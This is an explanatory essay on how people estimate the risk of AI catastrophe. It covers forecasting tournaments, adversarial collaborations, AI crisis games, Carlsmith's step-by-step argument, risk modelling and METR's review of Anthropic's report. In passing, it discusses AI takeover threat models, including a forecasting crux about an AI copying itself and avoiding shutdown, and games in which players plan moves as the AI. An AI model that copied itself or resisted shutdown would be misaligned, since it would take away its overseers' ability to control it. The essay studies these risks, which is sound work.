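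Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% chose the same range twice. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

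| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Awareness expansion would produce this pattern, because people who had heard few of the arguments had the most new possibilities to notice. But all the groups started at about the same level, and the less familiar ones finished higher. If the newcomers were only catching up, they should have finished near the estimates of people who had already read a great deal. Some newcomers may have overreacted to a case they would have discounted after reading the replies to it.

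Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people with little familiarity with the topic. One might have expected confidence to fall, since people who learn that they overlooked a serious danger have some reason to wonder what else they missed. The audience had also chosen to attend and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Having a second audience hear an equally skilled sceptic would have helped to separate the effect of new arguments from that of hearing mainly one side.

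### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer to think. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Just over half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate, biology or existential risk in general. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and read other teams' summaries, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

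Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts at the end:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

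*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues think this is easier to explain if participants looked for support for what they already believed, knowing that the answer would not embarrass them, than if they carefully weighed faint clues about the distant future. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. However, someone who expects danger only from much more powerful systems would also make moderate forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100.

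Participants disagreed about how many new ideas the discussion produced. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a superforecaster recalls that discussion yielded little after the first couple of weeks, and that other teams rarely thought of anything important that the superforecaster's own team had missed. An expert commenting on that account remembers persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they had not thought of. Each saw only a small part of the tournament, so both may be right. However, the superforecaster also noticed that superforecasters as a group became more sceptical about AI risk during the discussions.

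The same writer describes a case of awareness expansion on another subject. The writer had put the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.01%, but raised it 200-fold, to 2%, after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count as a natural cause under the tournament's rules. The few participants who took the idea seriously hardly agreed on how to model it, and the superforecasters' median for all natural causes stayed at 0.0043%. The writer also considered the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone will soon shut down, but left it out because it was too hard to handle, though a more systematic forecaster would have given it at least a rough figure.

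The scoring may have discouraged such large changes. For questions about dates after 2030, forecasters earned points by predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, perhaps because they were better forecasters or because they knew the other superforecasters' opinions well. A participant who thought of a danger that nobody else took seriously had little to gain from changing their forecast to reflect it.

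### AI forecasts that have resolved

By the middle of 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The AI questions among them are the nearest thing to a calibration check on these participants. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

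| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

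Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters' (the product of the four ratios). But they aren't independent, because all four results have the same explanation: language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Together they are therefore not much stronger evidence than a single question, which would give a ratio between about 2 and 4.

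The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Participants who were more accurate in the short run were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

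Being wrong about the speed of AI progress also doesn't show that someone is wrong about its danger. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1% under that assumption, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So even when the superforecasters assumed such AI would arrive, their median was half of the experts' median without that assumption. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and the resolved questions didn't cover that.

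Forecasters have since predicted AI progress more accurately. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a later survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five tests and fairly close on two more. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. One-year forecasts of test scores are easier than the tournament's three-year forecasts, and neither kind is much evidence about the chance of a disaster.

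### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intense exercise. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explore the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, mostly through its funder and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

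For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes. A crux here was a question that would resolve by about 2030 and whose answer should change people's estimates for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

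| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments with changing their minds, so even this small convergence may have had other causes, such as news about AI that spring.

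The gap does not seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on some large claims. The median participant in each camp gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. The groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

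One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics said that demonstrations of such dangers would change their minds, but they gave little weight to theoretical arguments for them. A new scenario therefore gave them almost no reason to raise their estimates unless a test demonstrated the danger.

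People in other fields also tend to keep their theories after adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The small shift in views on AI risk was not very unusual by comparison.

### Games about AI crises

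In other exercises, people play through an AI crisis instead of arguing about its probability. Researchers in Britain and the United States developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players lead governments and AI companies. Each turn, players decide what to research, what to regulate and whom to trust, and facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024, facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races between players were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep, and that computer security and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

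RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the 1990s for nuclear and information warfare, and has since adapted them to advanced AI. Players typically act as senior American officials in a future emergency, such as a large cyberattack in which AI systems may be acting on their own. They decide what to recommend to the president, then consider what the government should have done beforehand, a step that resembles a pre-mortem. One lesson RAND drew from its AI games is that the right response depends heavily on working out who or what is behind the attack.

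The AI Futures Project runs tabletop games in which players take roles such as the head of an AI company, the American president or the AI systems themselves. It ran about 25 of them while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*. Someone who plays the AI has to ask what the AI would want and how it could get it, and may think of a move that the company's safety staff had not considered.

The main published accounts of these three exercises contain lessons about strategy and preparation, which are relevant to whether plans improve. They do not compare players' estimates of the probability of catastrophe before and after a game, so they are not evidence that anyone's estimate became more accurate, or even that it changed.

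The share of games that end in disaster shouldn't be used as an estimate of the real risk, because it depends on the rules and on how people play. If the rules say that an AI turns against its makers on a roll of one or two on a six-sided die, it will do so in about a third of games, whatever the real chance is. Players may also take risks in a game that they wouldn't take in reality, or behave more responsibly than usual because they know that others are watching. Organisers could learn more, with almost no extra effort, by asking each player before and after the game how likely a real AI disaster is. They could also ask about signposts, such as whether two particular governments will sign an agreement on AI within a year.

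### Neglected dangers and vivid ones

When an estimate rises after one of these exercises, a reasonable explanation is that people had overlooked real dangers. Someone who has thought about AI for ten minutes may overlook missing causes as badly as the students with the incomplete fault trees did. The superforecasters who expected the world to keep changing slowly gave very low probabilities to the AI progress that followed.

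The other explanation is that vivid stories seem more likely than they are, as they did to the experts in Tetlock's exercise on Canada. The effect may be even stronger for stories about AI, since people have seen many films about machines that rebel and few about safety teams that fix faults. A group that thinks of 50 routes to catastrophe may also spend only a minute on each, which is long enough to imagine the route but not to find the reason it would fail.

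In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours with people who described the dangers. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either explanation. Their estimates should have risen a good deal if they had merely overlooked the dangers, and should also have risen if imagining a disaster always makes it seem more likely. Exposure may matter mostly to people who have not yet formed a settled view, as the Harvard results suggest, although the two studies differ in almost every other way.

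The two explanations lead to different predictions about questions that resolve soon. Suppose forecasters estimate the chances of 100 possible AI incidents in the coming year, and half of the forecasters first list ways each incident could happen. If listing makes them consider possibilities they had neglected, it should raise estimates more for the incidents that occur than for those that don't. If it only makes incidents more vivid, it should raise estimates about equally for both kinds of incident, or more for dramatic ones.

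Until someone runs such a test, forecasters can at least report how much evidence lies behind their estimates. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a risk separately. An expert might assign 5% to the evidence for a catastrophe and 60% to the evidence against it, leaving 35% uncommitted. An exercise that produced only stories should not change either figure much. If the expert gave only a single probability, a rise from 5% to 15% would not show that the exercise had produced no new evidence.

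### Routes and steps

Thinking in more detail can also lower an estimate. The effect depends on whether people list different routes to a catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, or the steps of a single route, all of which have to happen.

Suppose a forecaster thinks of six independent routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

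Each additional route raises the total. Now suppose she thinks of one route with six steps and gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is

0.8⁶ = 26%

Each additional step lowers the total probability. The two lists happen to give the same answer, but the first forecaster may find it surprisingly high because each risk was small, while the second may find it surprisingly low because each step was likely.

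A forecaster can also list the steps that lead to safety instead of those that lead to catastrophe. According to a comment on the institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group began its case by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The commenter says the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. If safety needs six things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Someone who instead lists six steps to catastrophe, and also gives each an 80% chance, would put the chance of catastrophe at 26%, nearly 50 points lower.

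Support theory predicts that naming the routes to an outcome will raise people's estimates of its probability. A team could guard against this by also listing the steps within its most worrying route and what could block each one. This doesn't cancel the bias exactly, but if the two methods give 26% and 3%, the team at least knows that its answer depends on how it asked the question.

### Carlsmith's six premises

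The best-known step-by-step estimate is in a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He gave each premise in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

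| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
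| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the first four premises' probabilities is about 14%, and the product of all six is about 5%. Small changes to the probabilities change that product a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases it to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 1.8%.

According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Among reviewers of his report who used the same premises, Soares put the total above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Breaking the question into six parts showed the reviewers where they disagreed but didn't bring their answers together.

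The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, calls the main danger of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that dividing an event into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, because people are reluctant to say 98% for any stage and fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They also forget other ways of reaching the same outcome. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at about 50% each.

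The point about learning from earlier stages can be made exact. Suppose a forecaster isn't sure whether the world is dangerous or fairly safe and gives each a 50% chance. In the dangerous world, each of six steps has a 95% chance, and in the safer one each has a 65% chance. The average is 80%, so she might multiply six 80s and get 26%. The correct answer is the average of the two products:

(0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) / 2 = (73.5% + 7.5%) / 2 = 41%

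If the early steps happen, that is evidence that she lives in the dangerous world, so she should give the later steps probabilities above 80%. Because she ignores this, her estimate leaves out more than a third of the risk.

Defenders of the method can reply that these are mistakes in using it, since Carlsmith stated each probability on the assumption that the previous premises held. Separate probabilities also let anyone who thinks his later figures are too low say which one and why, which isn't possible with a single number. His 5% covers only one kind of catastrophe before one date, so it excludes, for example, disasters that criminals cause with AI. A reader who treats it as the total risk from AI is making an assumption that he did not.

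Sceptics also object that long arguments about the future are usually wrong somewhere. One commenter on the adversarial collaboration suggests that the concerned group has little choice but to use them, because people who predict a break with history have no precedent to point to and must offer a theory, while their opponents can simply say that nothing of the kind has happened before. Another commenter replies that this is probably true but does not make long arguments any more reliable, and that the failure of such an argument to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. However, the superforecasters' record was weakest on AI progress, so their failure to be persuaded is weaker evidence on this subject than it would be on an election.

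### How scenarios become numbers

Some researchers want AI companies to produce such estimates formally, as nuclear operators do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Analysts first build scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, and then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios can't guide difficult choices without estimates, and that analysts who skip the scenarios leave out part of the danger.

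Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a recent procedure for turning one into the other, which researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk.
2. Break each scenario into steps with quantities attached, such as the number of attackers and their rate of success.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI assistance.
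4. Use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes them.
5. Combine the estimates into an overall level of risk.

In a made-up scenario, 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year on small companies. If 5% of attacks succeed and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 30 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $24 million. In this model, AI adds $14 million of expected damage a year, and anyone who doubts the 8% can replace it with another figure.

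The first step is where analysts usually assume, without noticing, that their scenarios are complete. The sum covers only the chosen scenarios, but a reader may take it for the whole risk. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the path from danger to harm. Suppose the nine cyber models together gave an expected loss of $140 million. If analysts believed that the models covered 70% of the risk, they should report $200 million. The additional $60 million is a catch-all for the risk the models don't cover, and leaving it out treats that risk as zero.

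Engineers have structured methods for finding risks they have missed. In one, called HAZOP, a team takes each feature of a system and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For a coding agent, applying "no" to human review prompts the team to ask what happens if reviewers approve everything without reading it. In another, analysts start from an accident and draw its possible causes as the bones of a fish, which is close to a pre-mortem on paper. Ziosi and colleagues write that these methods suit systems with clear limits but work less well for general-purpose AI, whose parts and users interact in complicated ways. The fishbone diagram, for example, does not represent competition between companies well.

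Ready-made catalogues of AI risks help people avoid blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that they can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents can mislead in the same way, because many rely on voluntary reports. Companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, and pay less attention to how people will use it and what it will be connected to. A company could check every item on its list and still miss an accident caused by giving an ordinary model access to the wrong database.

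Estimates also go wrong when analysts treat related failures as independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the second safeguard fails half the time when the first one does, perhaps because both rely on the same language model to detect problems, both fail 5% of the time. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI tends to leave out such dependencies. It also often measures only a model's abilities, which they regard as just one input to a risk estimate.

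A precise figure can hide all of these gaps. An expected loss of $24.3 million looks more reliable than "probably tens of millions", although both may rest on the same guess about criminals. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, partly to allow for the limits of their own assessments. Ziosi and colleagues list the completeness of risk models among the unsolved problems.

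Forecasts of whole scenarios can also be hard to interpret, because it may be unclear how much of the scenario must come true. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents an expert panel on AI, reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. This scenario includes prize-worthy novels, new cures for cancer and AI that outdoes any human software engineer. A 23% chance is a bold forecast if all of these must happen, but much less bold if the world only has to look more like this scenario than like the slower alternatives. One reader disputed that the summary described the experts' answers correctly. Anyone who uses such a figure in a risk model needs to know exactly which question the experts answered.

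### METR's challenge to Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in November and said it understated the acceleration.

METR, which had seen internal data, estimated in a separate assessment that month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

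People already knew that AI might speed up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy included the possibility, and the dispute was about the size of the speedup. A pre-mortem at the company could have listed "we are underestimating the acceleration" among many other entries, but METR had data to support the claim. Its finding is a good reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner. How much it should change the probability of a catastrophe is a separate question, because faster research might also speed up work on safety.

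The case depended on access and on METR's freedom to publish. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often choose and pay their outside assessors, decide what they may examine, and may be able to stop them from publishing unfavourable results. METR did publish its criticism, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Other forecasters therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement without being able to check most of the evidence behind it.
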